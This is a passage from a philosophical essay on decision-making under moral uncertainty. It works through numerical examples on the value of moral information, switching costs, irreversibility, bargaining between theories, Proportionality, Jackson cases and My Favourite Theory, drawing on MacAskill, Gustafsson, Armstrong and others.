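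Under a cautious rule, Alice compares the policies by their lowest combined utility anywhere in the range. For A and B this is 0.4. Policy E, the compromise worth 0.45 on both theories, has a combined utility of 0.45 throughout the range, so she should choose it, even though it isn't best at any precise credence. (MacAskill and colleagues use a related idea as an analogy: someone with no clue about the probabilities should go by the worst case.) Her choice can still jump under this rule. If her range always extends 0.1 either side of a midpoint, she should switch from B to E when the midpoint rises past 0.45 and from E to A when it passes 0.55.

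Alice could also act on the midpoint of her range. This would again give her a definite answer, but it would also bring back the original jump at 0.5. She would also treat a range from 0.4 to 0.6 the same as one from 0.1 to 0.9.

Finally, she could keep her current policy until another is better at every credence in the range. Starting from B, she would switch to A only when her midpoint passed 0.6, and switch back only when it fell below 0.4. She would reverse herself less often, but her choice would depend on which policy she started with, so two people with the same range of credences and the same options could permanently follow different policies.

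The choice between these rules matters most when the range of credences is wide. If the range runs only from 0.49 to 0.51, Alice loses at most 0.02 by choosing either A or B, whichever credence in the range is used.

### Paying for moral information

Near p*, the agent has little reason to care which policy she picks but a strong reason to find out more. If she could learn which theory was true before choosing between A and B, she would be certain of a payoff of 1 on that theory. Without learning it, she can expect the larger of p and 1 − p. The information is therefore worth

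1 − max(p, 1 − p).

In this example, the value of learning the true theory is 0.1 at a credence of 0.9, 0.49 at 0.51 and 0.5 at the threshold p*. For any two policies, this value is the smaller of p · Δu and (1 − p) · Δv. These are equal at p*, so the value always peaks there.

A good compromise makes the information less valuable. If Susan had to give the whole vial to one patient, learning whether chimpanzee welfare counts would be worth 25 to her at a credence of 0.5. Because she can split the vial, it is worth only 1.5.

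MacAskill and colleagues apply this reasoning to moral inquiry. They define moral information as anything that should change a person's credence in a fundamental moral claim, whether an argument, an intuition or an experience. In one of their examples, a gifted student from a poor family could become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30% each, or become a charity worker and save 100 lives in poor countries. She has 95% credence in a theory on which benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5% in an impartial theory.

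If saving a stranger's life is worth 1 on the first theory, the law career is worth 0.3 × 22 × 100 = 660 on both theories. The charity career is worth 100 on the first and 10,000 on the second, so its expected value is 595 at her 5% credence in the second, impartial theory. She should therefore choose law, but only narrowly, because charity becomes better once that credence passes about 5.7%. Choosing charity now would lose her 65 units of expected value. Learning which theory is true would be worth 0.05 × (10,000 − 660) = 467 units, about seven times as much.

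The law career produces 16.5 units a year, so if she has forty years to divide between study and work, she should be willing to spend just over sixteen of them studying ethics to get the answer. MacAskill and colleagues don't conclude that she should study for that long, since a few years might teach her most of what she needs. If people do the most good late in their careers, long study would also mean giving up more good than this calculation counts.

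Their other example allows for inquiry that doesn't give certainty. The head of a foundation has $10 million to spend. Every $100 would buy either one extra year of very good human life, through malaria prevention, or a cage-free year for 3,800 hens. She has 99% credence that better conditions for hens have no value, and 1% that a hen's cage-free year is worth a hundredth of a good human year. The malaria grant is worth 100,000 human years. The hen grant is worth 3.8 million if hens matter, so its expected value is 38,000. She should switch to it only if her credence that hens matter rises above 2.6%.

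She could consult the philosophical literature on animals first. How much she should give up to do this depends on how often she thinks the literature is right about moral questions.

| How often the literature is right | Her credence that hens matter if the literature says so | Most she should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | 2.9% | $0.3 million |
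| 70% | 2.3% | Nothing |

In the last row, even a favourable verdict would leave her credence below the 2.6% threshold, so she would fund malaria prevention whatever she read. The literature is useful to her only if it is right more than about 73% of the time. On this analysis, moral information is valuable only if it could move the agent's credence across a threshold.

MacAskill (2014) argues in *Normative Uncertainty* that moral information is often very valuable, because small changes in moral assumptions can radically change the value of a person's options and further inquiry would overturn many of those assumptions. Yet foundations and governments spend almost nothing on it. MacAskill thinks the argument requires only that moral claims can be true or false and that people can have better or worse evidence for them, so it doesn't presuppose objective moral facts. For example, someone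 who thinks moral truth depends on her own deepest desires can still be wrong about what those desires are.

Christian Tarsney raised a different objection, that people who change their moral views after studying ethics may be overconfident about the latest argument they have come across. MacAskill and colleagues reply that overconfidence can also stop people from changing their minds when they should. The objection still affects the calculation, because the foundation's head should pay $2.3 million only if the literature is right 90% of the time, and she can't easily check that.

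### Credences that wander across the threshold

Suppose Alice reads a lot of moral philosophy, and her credence in theory 1 moves from 0.49 to 0.51 and back every few months. If she follows the rule each time, she repeatedly starts and stops giving. Each reversal gains her very little combined utility, so it can be a mistake if switching has even modest downsides, such as breaking a commitment to a charity or having to rebuild savings she had given away.

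Let c be the cost of switching in combined utility, and let T be the number of periods left, with advantages of Δu and Δv in each. If her credence stays where it is, switching pays only if

T · (Δu + Δv) · |p − p*| > c.

With c = 0.5, T = 10 and both advantages equal to 1, she should switch only if her credence is more than 0.025 past the threshold of 0.5, so between 0.475 and 0.525 she should continue with what she is doing. This band extends 0.0025 either side of the threshold with a hundred periods left, and 0.25 with one period left. Armstrong's robot had a similar band when travel took time.

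Inside the band, what the agent should do depends on what she did before. The rule that keeps the current policy until another wins throughout a range of credences has the same effect, but here even an ordinary maximiser with a precise credence has a reason to act this way. Her policy still jumps from one extreme to the other, at 0.525 when her credence is rising and at 0.475 when it is falling.

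If she expects her credence to keep moving, she should often wait even outside the band. Suppose she is following B, her credence in A is 0.53, and a book she is reading will raise it to 0.58 or lower it to 0.48 within one period, with equal probability. After that it won't change. If she switches to A now, she gains 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 in expectation and loses 0.5 by switching, for a net gain of 0.1. If she finishes the book first, she forgoes 0.06 in the first period and then switches only if her credence has risen to 0.58. Switching then gains her 9 × 0.16 − 0.5 = 0.94 over the remaining nine periods. The probability of this is one half, so the expected gain from waiting is 0.47.

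An agent can also prepare for changes of mind by making it easier to switch. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that divides its funding among several worldviews, says one advantage of building up staff who can work in many causes is that it can adjust if the worldview it finds most plausible changes.

### Choices that can't be undone

An irreversible choice is like one with an unlimited penalty for switching back. Suppose that A is irreversible and B isn't, that ten periods remain, and that the agent will learn the true theory after the first. If her credence p in the theory that favors A is 0.51, committing to A has an expected value of 10 × 0.51 = 5.1. Choosing B for one period and then following the true theory has an expected value of 0.49 + 9 = 9.49. She should commit to A immediately only if 10p is greater than (1 − p) + 9, which requires a credence above about 0.91.

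The threshold would be 0.5 if A were reversible, since she could then correct either choice after one period, or if she were never going to learn anything more. The case for waiting therefore depends on both irreversibility and learning. It is strongest near p*, where a period spent on the wrong policy loses the least value and information is worth most.

When the stakes are high enough, waiting can be right even far from the threshold. MacAskill gives the example of human extinction, as judged by someone with 80% credence that bringing new people into existence is bad and 20% that it is good, with each life counting equally either way. If humanity could otherwise last two million years, with ten billion lives a century, extinction now would prevent 2 × 10¹⁴ lives and, by this person's credences, have an expected benefit of 1.2 × 10¹⁴.

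Now suppose that 300 years of research would settle the question. Waiting would add 3 × 10¹⁰ lives, an expected loss of 2.4 × 10¹⁰ given the 80% chance that new lives are bad. But there is a 20% chance of discovering that new lives are good and so preserving 2 × 10¹⁴ units of value, an expected gain of 4 × 10¹³. This gain is more than a thousand times the loss. MacAskill concludes that we have strong reason to prevent extinction in the near term, even if we think extinction would probably be good.

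He doesn't think the argument depends on certainty from the research. The lives of the next few centuries are only about 0.02% of the total, while the chance that we will change our minds in that time is probably above 1%. But the argument does depend on people in 300 years acting on what they have learned. If they would do the same thing whatever the research showed, the research would have no value for this decision.

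Waiting can be irreversible too. A child who dies of malaria this year can't benefit from a bed net that Alice buys next year. If she wants to keep her options open, she has to consider what each policy would rule out, including waiting.

### Wei Dai's problem

The best policy can also change drastically when an agent learns a fact about the world, even if its moral credences stay the same. Wei Dai (2014), in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, describes a deal between two people who don't know how much computation the universe can support. They think the limit is equally likely to be about 10¹²⁰ operations or unimaginably more. Tom is a total utilitarian who gives distant future lives almost full weight. Eve is an egoist who wants her benefits soon. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, if the universe is small, and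 that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is large. Tom accepts because extra resources could do so much more good in the large universe.

Dai then supposes that one person is unsure whether to agree with Tom or Eve. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had suggested that such a person imagine a parliament of delegates for the different theories. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) give each theory delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and say the person should do what the parliament would decide. The delegates could trade votes as Tom and Eve trade money. Those who cared most about the far future would give up their votes in small universes to gain votes in large ones. Dai says physicists now think the universe is probably small, so the far future would have almost no influence on what the person should do.

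Dai later raised the same problem in a comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date?*. An agent who normalises her theories while unsure of the universe's size can end up putting almost all her effort into total utilitarianism if she learns that the universe is larger than expected, and almost none if she learns that it is smaller.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 1% chance that the universe is large. On theory 1, a version of total utilitarianism, following A is worth 1 in a small universe and 1,000 in a large one, and following B is worth nothing. On theory 2, following B is worth 1 in either universe, and following A is worth nothing. The expected gap between A and B is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2. Dividing each theory's utilities by its gap puts both theories on a common scale, where p* is 0.5 for an agent who must choose before learning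 the universe's size.

| | A's advantage on theory 1 | B's advantage on theory 2 | Threshold credence in theory 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size unknown | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Small universe | 0.09 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Large universe | 91 | 1 | 0.01 |

An agent with a credence of 0.9 in theory 1 should follow B if she learns that the universe is small. With a credence of only 0.02, she should follow A if she learns that it is large.

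In reply, Armstrong proposed normalising separately for each possible universe size. In the example, A and B would then have equal advantages in both universes, and the threshold would always be 0.5. He saw this as only a partial answer. A theory's average utility after separate normalisation differs from its average utility normalised once, so the agent would be maximising something different. Total utilitarianism would also get less weight than before in large universes and more in small ones. He left open whether there was an obvious improvement.

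Separate normalisation has another drawback. Suppose the agent has equal credence in the two theories, and a compromise policy achieves 70% of the best attainable value on each theory in either universe. If she normalises separately, she should follow the compromise whatever she learns. But she would do better on both theories by planning to follow A in a large universe and B in a small one, since she can then expect about 91% of the best attainable value on theory 1 and 99% on theory 2. Dai made this point about trades in general and took it as a reason to doubt the parliamentary model. Without trades, though, an agent may choose an option that is worse than an available alternative according to every theory she takes seriously.

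### Agreements made in advance

The agent could get these gains by treating the plan as a binding agreement between her theories, made before she learns the size of the universe. But people rarely make such agreements in advance. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai recalls his earlier suggestion that an agent who should have made such an agreement might rationally behave as if she had. He accepts that a total utilitarian may have reasons to reject this. In a small universe, she would be giving up influence in return for a benefit in a large universe that she now knows doesn't exist.

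One possible answer is to honour only the agreements that the theories' advocates would have made if they had known what the agent knows now. If they had known the size of the universe, they would have had nothing to bet on, so a total utilitarian would keep her influence. But an agent who expects to apply this test also loses the gains from the bet.

A commenter on Dai's original post doubted that people could keep such a deal. Someone might promise to make enormous sacrifices for the far future if the universe turned out to be large, then find that living this way left her too miserable to work well for years. If she can't keep that promise, she can't fairly demand the corresponding concession in a small universe.

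Agreements can also cover several decisions. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss an example by Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours the extinction work. Common sense strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving to homeless people. If imaginary representatives of the two theories bargain over both decisions together, each gets their way on the decision that matters more under their theory, so Jenny lets two die and funds the extinction work. If they bargain over one decision at a time, they have nothing to exchange, and the solution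 is to toss a coin for each decision.

This is a reason to settle everything in one agreement at the start, but her credences may change later. Another commenter on Dai's post argued that the parliamentary model faces a problem either way. If the parliament decides only the next action, it misses exchanges over time that would be better according to every theory. If it decides everything at once, the agent can't respond to what she learns about ethics, unless the agreement covers every way her credences might change, weighted by its probability. The commenter thought the second option was probably better, though messy.

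An agreement that ignores later changes in credence can lose a lot of expected value. Suppose an agent with a credence of 0.5 in theory 1 commits to following A for five years and B for the next five. If her credence has risen to 0.9 by the sixth year, each remaining year of B has an expected value (0.9 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.8 lower than a year of A. The loss is small only while her credence stays near the threshold.

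An agent who maximises combined utility on one fixed scale does not need to be bound to an agreement that allows for changes in credence. Apart from switching costs, her best advance plan is to follow whichever policy is best by her credences at each later time, which she would do even without a plan. In Dai's case, she is tempted to abandon the plan only if she renormalises after learning the size of the universe, because she then judges the policies on a different scale from the one she used to make the plan.

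## Whether action should follow credence in proportion

An agent can pay for moral information, allow for the costs of switching, and still find that a barely perceptible change of mind tells her to reverse the way she lives. Many people feel that this can't be right. We can set out their complaint, the continuity objection, as an argument:

1. Credences of 0.49 and 0.51 in theory 1 reflect almost the same evidence.
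2. Almost the same evidence should not call for radically different actions.
3. Maximising expected choiceworthiness calls for radically different actions at 0.49 and 0.51.
4. So maximising expected choiceworthiness is the wrong rule.

The first premise is hard to deny, since reading one essay might raise Alice's credence from the lower value to the higher. The third premise is true only when the frontier is flat or dented near the point where the agent switches, so the argument fails where the frontier is well rounded. Most of the dispute is about the second premise.

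### Near-ties in ordinary choices

Choices under factual uncertainty are a good test because few people have a theory about them to defend. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a standard case in which a hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts and water is rising. If the rescuer blocks the shaft they are in, all of them survive, if the rescuer blocks the other shaft, all of them drown, and if the rescuer blocks neither, ten die.

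Let q be the probability that the miners are in shaft A. Blocking A saves 100q miners on average, and blocking neither shaft saves 90. The rescuer should leave both shafts open at q = 0.89 and block A at q = 0.91. The evidence is almost the same in both cases, but blocking A at q = 0.91 carries a 9% risk of killing everyone, while leaving both shafts open carries no such risk. Hardly anyone would conclude that the rescuer has the wrong decision rule, or that she should look for an action halfway between the two.

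A defender of the second premise can answer that the rescuer has a single aim, saving miners, and that only her means change at 0.9. Alice, however, switches from serving one set of values to serving another when her credence crosses 0.5. Kaczmarek and colleagues make the related suggestion that a rule for moral uncertainty should identify good compromises between theories, not good gambles. But a defender who answers this way can no longer claim that the premise is about evidence in general. It is then about how to treat rival moral theories, and it needs a separate argument.

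The premise is easier to accept in a weaker form, on which almost the same evidence should lead to almost the same assessment of the options. Maximising satisfies this, since an agent whose credence is just above or just below a threshold considers the two options nearly equal. On this reading the third premise no longer counts against maximising, because the agent's assessments barely change even when the chosen action does.

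### Verdicts that vary continuously

A recent dispute about imprecise beliefs depends on the same distinction. In August 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, held *Cluelessness Critiques Week* to collect responses to Anthony DiGiovanni's series of essays on whether altruists can compare the consequences of their actions at all. The responses criticized, among other things, the maximality rule, under which an agent should prefer A to B only if A has the higher expected value on every probability her evidence allows.

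Critics of the maximality rule object that a slight change in evidence can abruptly change its verdict. Suppose the expected value of an action, compared with doing nothing, is somewhere between −0.001 and 1,000,000. The rule gives no preference between the two. If slight new evidence raises the lower limit to 0.001, the rule gives a full preference for the action. The limits of such ranges are usually vague, so the verdict can depend on exactly where someone chose to set them. The critics therefore prefer rules whose verdicts vary continuously.

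One such rule measures how strongly the range favours an option. If A's advantage over B runs from a negative number l to a positive number h, the measure is (l + h)/(h − l). It is 0 when the range is centred on zero and approaches 1 as the lower limit approaches zero. The table applies it to Alice, whose credence in theory 1 now covers a range 0.2 wide.

| Range of credences | A's advantage over B | Maximality rule | Graded measure |
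|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.60 | −0.20 to 0.20 | No preference | 0 |
| 0.45 to 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.30 | No preference | 0.5 |
| 0.49 to 0.69 | −0.02 to 0.38 | No preference | 0.9 |
| 0.51 to 0.71 | 0.02 to 0.42 | A | 1 |

The last column changes gradually, which seems an improvement on a rule that treats the first three rows alike. (Someone who thinks the evidence favours no credence in the range over any other will doubt that its midpoint means anything.) But Alice still has to keep her money or give it away. If she picks whichever policy the measure favours, she switches completely when the midpoint of her range passes 0.5. Ordinary maximising already meets the weaker demand that the verdict change continuously, and meeting it doesn't make her actions change continuously.

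### From continuity to proportion

Making Alice's action continuous in her credence wouldn't satisfy the objector either. When returns diminish very slowly, the share she should keep changes continuously but can still swing from 2% to 98% between credences of 0.49 and 0.51. Anyone who dislikes a jump at 0.5 will dislike this just as much, so the complaint must be that her action changes too fast.

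Suppose the share of resources that Alice devotes to a theory may never change by more than her credence in it does. Suppose also that she devotes nothing to a theory in which she has no credence and everything to one of which she is certain. Then the share must always equal her credence. As her credence rises from 0 to p, the share can grow to at most p. As her credence rises from p to 1, the share can gain at most 1 − p, and it must reach 1, so it must have been at least p at credence p. Any other rule with the same endpoints must somewhere change the share by more than her credence changes.

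Kaczmarek and colleagues call the resulting view *Proportionality*. An agent with x% credence in a theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends. They base this on their intuition about a case they call Torn Up, in which Jane intends to give away her fortune. One theory implies that she should give it all to deworming pills for distant children, and another that she should give it all to local soup kitchens. After much thought, she still can't decide between them. It seems to them that she should divide the money according to her credences, and they think many people would agree. Some large donors already give in roughly this way, including the funders of Open Philanthropy, who have pledged billions of dollars.

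The philosophers point out two features of the case that support the intuition. Soup kitchens neither help nor hinder deworming, so the two halves of a divided gift don't interfere with each other. And this decision is important compared with Jane's others under both theories, so there is no obvious reason to follow one theory here and make up for it by following the other elsewhere.

Maximising gives a different answer. In the worked version, Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming is worth five times as much as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d% to deworming, her donations are worth 100 + 4d on the first theory and 500 − 4d on the second. Weighted by her credences, the combined utility is 260 + 0.8d, which is highest when she gives everything to deworming.

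| Gift to deworming | First theory (0.6) | Second theory (0.4) | Combined utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 100 | 340 |
| 60% | 340 | 260 | 308 |

Dividing the money in proportion gives Jane 32 units less than she could have achieved, a loss of about 9%. With these payoffs, the loss never exceeds 13%, whatever her credences. It is zero when her credences are equal, because every division then has the same combined utility. The intuition is therefore weak evidence against maximising if it comes from picturing someone evenly torn. It counts against the rule only if it persists at credences of 60:40 or 75:25.

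The loss is small only because the two theories have equal stakes. For Makins's lottery winner, giving everything to the charity had a combined utility of 424. If she divides the money by her credences, with 40% for the charity and the rest for her relatives, the combined utility falls to about 194. Proportionality ignores how much is at stake under each theory, so it can lose more than half of the attainable value.

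### Choices that Jane can't divide

Kaczmarek and colleagues set two limits on their principle. The first is that many choices can't be divided. In their version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless someone pushes George, a man with a heavy backpack, into its path. An agent has 10% credence in a theory that tells her to push him and 90% in one that forbids it. She can't push him 10% of the way. Even if she could dangle his legs over the track, so that he survived and one of the strangers was saved, she would be violating his rights rather than respecting 90% of them.

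She could keep the proportion by randomising, with a 10% chance of pushing. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. Newberry and Ord object to letting a random process settle what is permissible. It does seem odd that someone who is 90% sure an act is an outrage might be right to commit it because of how a die landed.

They propose instead that the agent do whatever the lottery would be most likely to select. This protects George but brings back the jump. When there are two options and the theories' advocates have nothing to bargain over, the lottery is most likely to select whatever the more probable theory recommends, so the agent's choice reverses at a credence of 0.5. The finite-menu argument already implied that any such rule must jump somewhere if it follows a theory when the agent is certain of it. Proportionality makes change gradual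 only when the agent has something to divide or is willing to leave the choice to chance.

### Jackson cases

The second limit comes from cases named after Frank Jackson, in which the best choice under uncertainty is one the agent knows is second best. Jill's drug A was an example, and so is leaving both shafts open when the miners could be in either. In a moral Jackson case, no theory ranks the right choice first. Proportionality can't lead to that choice, because it assigns resources only to what each theory ranks first.

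In the philosophers' example, ten giraffes are in shaft A and twenty canaries are in shaft B. Blocking a shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. If the agent blocks neither, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. There are enough bricks to partly block both, but the debris would kill all the animals. The agent has equal credence in Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, which gives canaries a lower moral status, set in the example at a quarter of a giraffe's.

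| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view | Average as given | Average with Singer's figures halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 | 13.5 | 9 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent treats the bricks as the resource and divides them equally, she kills every animal, which is the worst result on both views. Blocking neither achieves 90% of the best attainable value on each. (The philosophers' own table lists 16 and 8 for blocking neither, but six giraffes and twelve canaries come to 18 and 9.)

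Kaczmarek and colleagues answer by imagining that representatives of the two views bargain before a lottery decides which of them controls the choice. Without an agreement, Singer's representative would block B and Kagan's would block A, so a fair coin would give them expected values of 15 and 7.5 respectively. If they block neither option, they get 18 and 9, so both accept that. The proportional share still determines what each representative gets if they don't agree, but it no longer determines what the agent does.

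Philosophers often cite Jackson cases in favour of maximising, but in this case maximising supports their answer, blocking neither, only on some scales. If a giraffe's life is worth 1 on both views, blocking neither scores 13.5 and blocking B scores 12.5. If Singer's figures were three times as large, blocking B would score higher, at 32.5 against 31.5. Halving Singer's original figures makes the two views mirror images, as would any of the five normalisation methods that Armstrong compared. Blocking neither is then best at any credence in Singer's view between 0.2 and 0.8. Both representatives prefer it to the lottery over exactly the same range. Bargaining has the advantage of not needing a common scale, since each representative compares only her own view's figures.

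Dividing resources also fails when the theories recommend opposite things. In another of the philosophers' cases, Jane splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism, which favours funding fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong and contraception is the best cause. Suppose that giving everything to either cause is worth 10 on the theory that favours it and −10 on the other. Splitting the gift equally between the two causes is then worth 0 on both theories, while giving it all to bed nets is worth 3 on both. The philosophers think she should buy the bed nets, and on these figures that choice also maximises expected value whenever her credence in total utilitarianism is between 0.35 and 0.65.

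### What the losing side would have accepted

Armstrong defends winner-takes-all by asking what an advocate of the losing theory would have wanted before she knew it would lose. An advocate of theory 2, which values only turns in the right-hand square, knows that Armstrong's robot will be unsure between two theories and that hers has an even chance of being the more probable one. If the robot maximises, she has an even chance of getting every turn, so she gets half of them on average. If it keeps moving between the two squares and turns back at each end, she gets only a quarter. She should therefore favour winner-takes-all in advance, and would object only after learning that her theory had lost.

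The argument shows less than it first seems to, since alternation does badly here only because crossing takes time. As stays get longer, its result approaches half the turns. If crossing were instantaneous, the advocate would have no reason to prefer either arrangement, and the argument would show only that she has no complaint about the jump. Armstrong also notes that, in advance, following the *less* probable theory or one picked at random would suit her equally well.

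Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, breaks that tie by calculating how we should expect credences to change if a given theory is true. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories and is about to read an argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.51. The argument is equally likely to favour either theory. If theory 2 is true, the chance that the argument favours it is 0.51 × 0.5/0.5, or 0.51. An advocate who assumes her theory is true should therefore expect 51% of the turns from a robot that follows the more probable theory, and only 49% from one that follows the less probable theory.

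Armstrong's argument requires that the theories be equally easy to satisfy and equally likely to end up the more probable one. It also requires that their aims be mutually exclusive, meaning whatever scores on one scores nothing on the other, and that returns be linear, so the thousandth turn is worth as much as the first. The table compares what an advocate of either theory should expect, before knowing which will be more probable, when these last two conditions hold and when they fail.

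| Situation | Favoured theory gets its preferred extreme | Even split or compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive aims, linear returns, instant crossing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, with time lost in crossing | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Compromise squares worth 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Those squares, and antagonistic ones worth 1.5 and −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| A share x is worth √x | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| A share x is worth x² | 0.5 | 0.25 |

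Where compromises are good or returns diminish, both advocates would reject winner-takes-all, but so would a maximiser with credences near 0.5, who picks the better column in every row. They agree because an advocate with an even chance of winning averages a policy's payoffs when her side wins and when it loses, and since the situations are symmetric, this is the same sum as a maximiser's at equal credences. The argument's contribution is that each advocate can do the sum in her own theory's terms, without a common scale.

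The fourth row is the hardest to accept. It implies that both advocates should agree in advance to a policy that leaves the loser worse off than if the robot had stayed put, and Armstrong accepts this implication.

When one theory is less likely than the other to come out ahead, its advocate has a reason to refuse winner-takes-all. If her chance is 30%, she should expect 30% of the turns, and would do better with a coin toss or long alternating stays. Armstrong thinks this is the usual situation when people worry about an AI that learns human values. Such a system may favour simple theories, while the right theory of what people care about is probably complicated and so tends to get too low a credence. He would correct the credences if possible and otherwise force the system to be fairer between the theories. That fairness offers no assurance if the system isn't considering the right theory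 at all.

For the same reason, the argument is little help to someone whose credences have been 0.9 and 0.1 for years. The advocate of the less probable theory can foresee that it will hardly ever be the favourite. She would get a tenth of the resources under Proportionality but almost nothing under winner-takes-all. Armstrong's argument is a reply to the complaint about jumps between theories with nearly equal credence, and it doesn't resolve the complaint that a minority theory never has any influence.

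His set-up also rules out learning, since the robot can't find out more about which theory is right. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, said that if an agent can learn, committing to the most probable theory or to the weighted sum is almost always worse than learning. Armstrong agreed that it would be a mistake to treat a learning process as if it weren't one.

### Does the wish to split reflect diminishing returns?

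Armstrong thinks the robot's behaviour looks wrong because people know that their values have diminishing returns, even when an example stipulates otherwise. His test is to take two small changes to the world that cancel out in value and make each a million times larger, which will usually leave the world much worse. If he is right, the wish to divide Jane's fortune is sound but gives no reason to abandon maximising, because maximising also recommends dividing it once the utility functions include the diminishing returns.

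Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that maximising can produce a proportional split, but only if returns diminish at exactly the right rate, which was an η of 1 in Alice's budget. This coincidence is less remarkable than it sounds, because that rate is common in economics, where it means that value rises with the logarithm of spending.

A more serious difficulty is that other people also fund Jane's causes. Suppose each cause already receives K times her fortune, and its value rises with the logarithm of its total funding, on the same scale for both. To maximise expected value, she should give a share of (2K + 1)p − K to the cause that theory 1 recommends, or the nearest possible share if this is below 0 or above 1.

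| Existing funding for each cause, as a multiple of Jane's fortune | Credences at which she should divide her gift |
|---|---|
| 0 | All between 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.333 to 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.476 to 0.524 |
| 1,000 | 0.4998 to 0.5002 |

Jane's own gift should match her credences only in the first row. In the others, she should try to bring *everyone's* combined spending on the two causes into line with those credences, so if one cause is underfunded by that standard, she should give it her whole gift. Kaczmarek and colleagues themselves treat returns as linear in the case of fertility and contraception, because Jane's wealth is small compared with what the world spends on such causes.

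Diminishing returns can therefore justify dividing resources when a foundation dominates its field or a person is planning a whole life, but not when Alice is giving away £20. Anyone who still feels that she should divide it is either carrying over a habit from larger choices or responding to something else, such as the thought that each theory deserves influence in proportion to its credibility.

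If the wish to split depends on how quickly returns diminish, it should weaken when the gift is tiny relative to the causes' existing funding, and the preferred split should move towards equality when returns diminish faster. If it depends on credibility, the split should stay at 60:40 whatever the returns. Jane's case can't distinguish between the two explanations because it doesn't specify the size of her fortune or how much funding the two causes already have.

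### Following the most probable theory

People who dislike jumps sometimes choose to act on the theory they find most plausible, a rule philosophers call My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson, who proposed versions of it with Torpman in 2014, thinks many people live this way, deciding that they are Kantians or utilitarians and trying to act accordingly. The rule doesn't require a common scale for comparing theories, but the best policy still jumps when one theory overtakes another in plausibility.

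In Gustafsson's first example, an agent chooses between going up, worth 5 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2, and going down, worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she should go up as soon as her credence in theory 1 passes 0.5. On these figures, an agent maximising expected value would go up only above 0.75, because going up gains 1 on theory 1 and loses 3 on theory 2. If the loss were 300, the maximiser's threshold would be above 0.99, while the threshold under My Favourite Theory would still be 0.5. The usual objection is that the rule ignores these stakes. Gustafsson replies that comparing a loss of 3 on one theory with a gain of 1 on another is meaningless without an exchange rate between them, and that moral theories don't supply one.

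The switching point also depends on how the agent counts theories. MacAskill imagines someone almost certain of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, but unsure how much extra weight. Suppose she gives 10% credence to utilitarianism and divides the other 90% equally between ten versions of prioritarianism. Each version gets only 9%, so utilitarianism is her favourite theory, even where all ten versions agree that another option is better. A maximiser avoids this problem because she adds up the credences of theories that agree. Gustafsson answers that if the ten versions belong together, there must be a principled way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it too.

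He nevertheless rejects the rule, because of what happens when credences are about to change. An agent begins with equal credence in two theories. She knows that a newly published argument will raise one of them by ε, which is less than 1/4, but not which. If it favours theory 1, she will face the choice just described. If it favours theory 2, she will face the same choice with the theories' payoffs exchanged. (Gustafsson admits that it may seem strange for the argument to determine her options, and gives a more complex case without this feature.) Following her favourite means going up both times. On the assumption that theory 1 is true, this plan has an expected value of

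(1/2 + ε) · 5 + (1/2 − ε) · 1 = 3 + 4ε,

and the result is the same for theory 2. Going down both times is worth 4 on either theory, which is more, because ε is less than 1/4. If the argument shifts her credence by 0.01, the figures are 3.04 and 4. She can be certain beforehand that her plan is worse than another by the standards of whichever theory is true, and the calculation compares values only within each theory.

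This is Armstrong's advance agreement without the condition about exclusive aims. Because a good compromise is available, advocates of both theories would want the agent to take it instead of following the winning theory.

Gustafsson extends the argument to several other rules that don't use comparisons between theories, including variance normalisation. His example already shows how a maximiser can go wrong this way. If she normalises each two-option menu separately, the gaps of 1 and 3 become equal, her threshold moves to 0.5, and she goes up both times, as she would under My Favourite Theory. A maximiser who uses one fixed scale for both choices, with the units as given, goes down both times.

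## Rules that make the choice vary gradually

A maximiser who keeps to one fixed scale avoids the trap in Gustafsson's example, but her policy still jumps wherever the frontier is straight or dented. To make it change gradually, she needs another rule, which will sometimes give her less combined utility. We can compare the rules on a single case. Let policies A and B have payoffs of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the agent randomise, following A with probability y. Her expected payoffs are then y on theory 1 and 1 − y on theory 2. If her credence p in theory 1 is above 0.5, a maximiser sets y to 1. A lower y loses (1 − y) · (2p − 1) in combined utility, and the losses for credences below 0.5 are symmetric.

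### Mixing near the threshold

The most direct remedy is to replace the jump with a ramp. The agent picks a width δ. She follows b when p is below p* − δ and a when p is above p* + δ. In between, she follows a with probability

y = (p − p* + δ) / (2δ).

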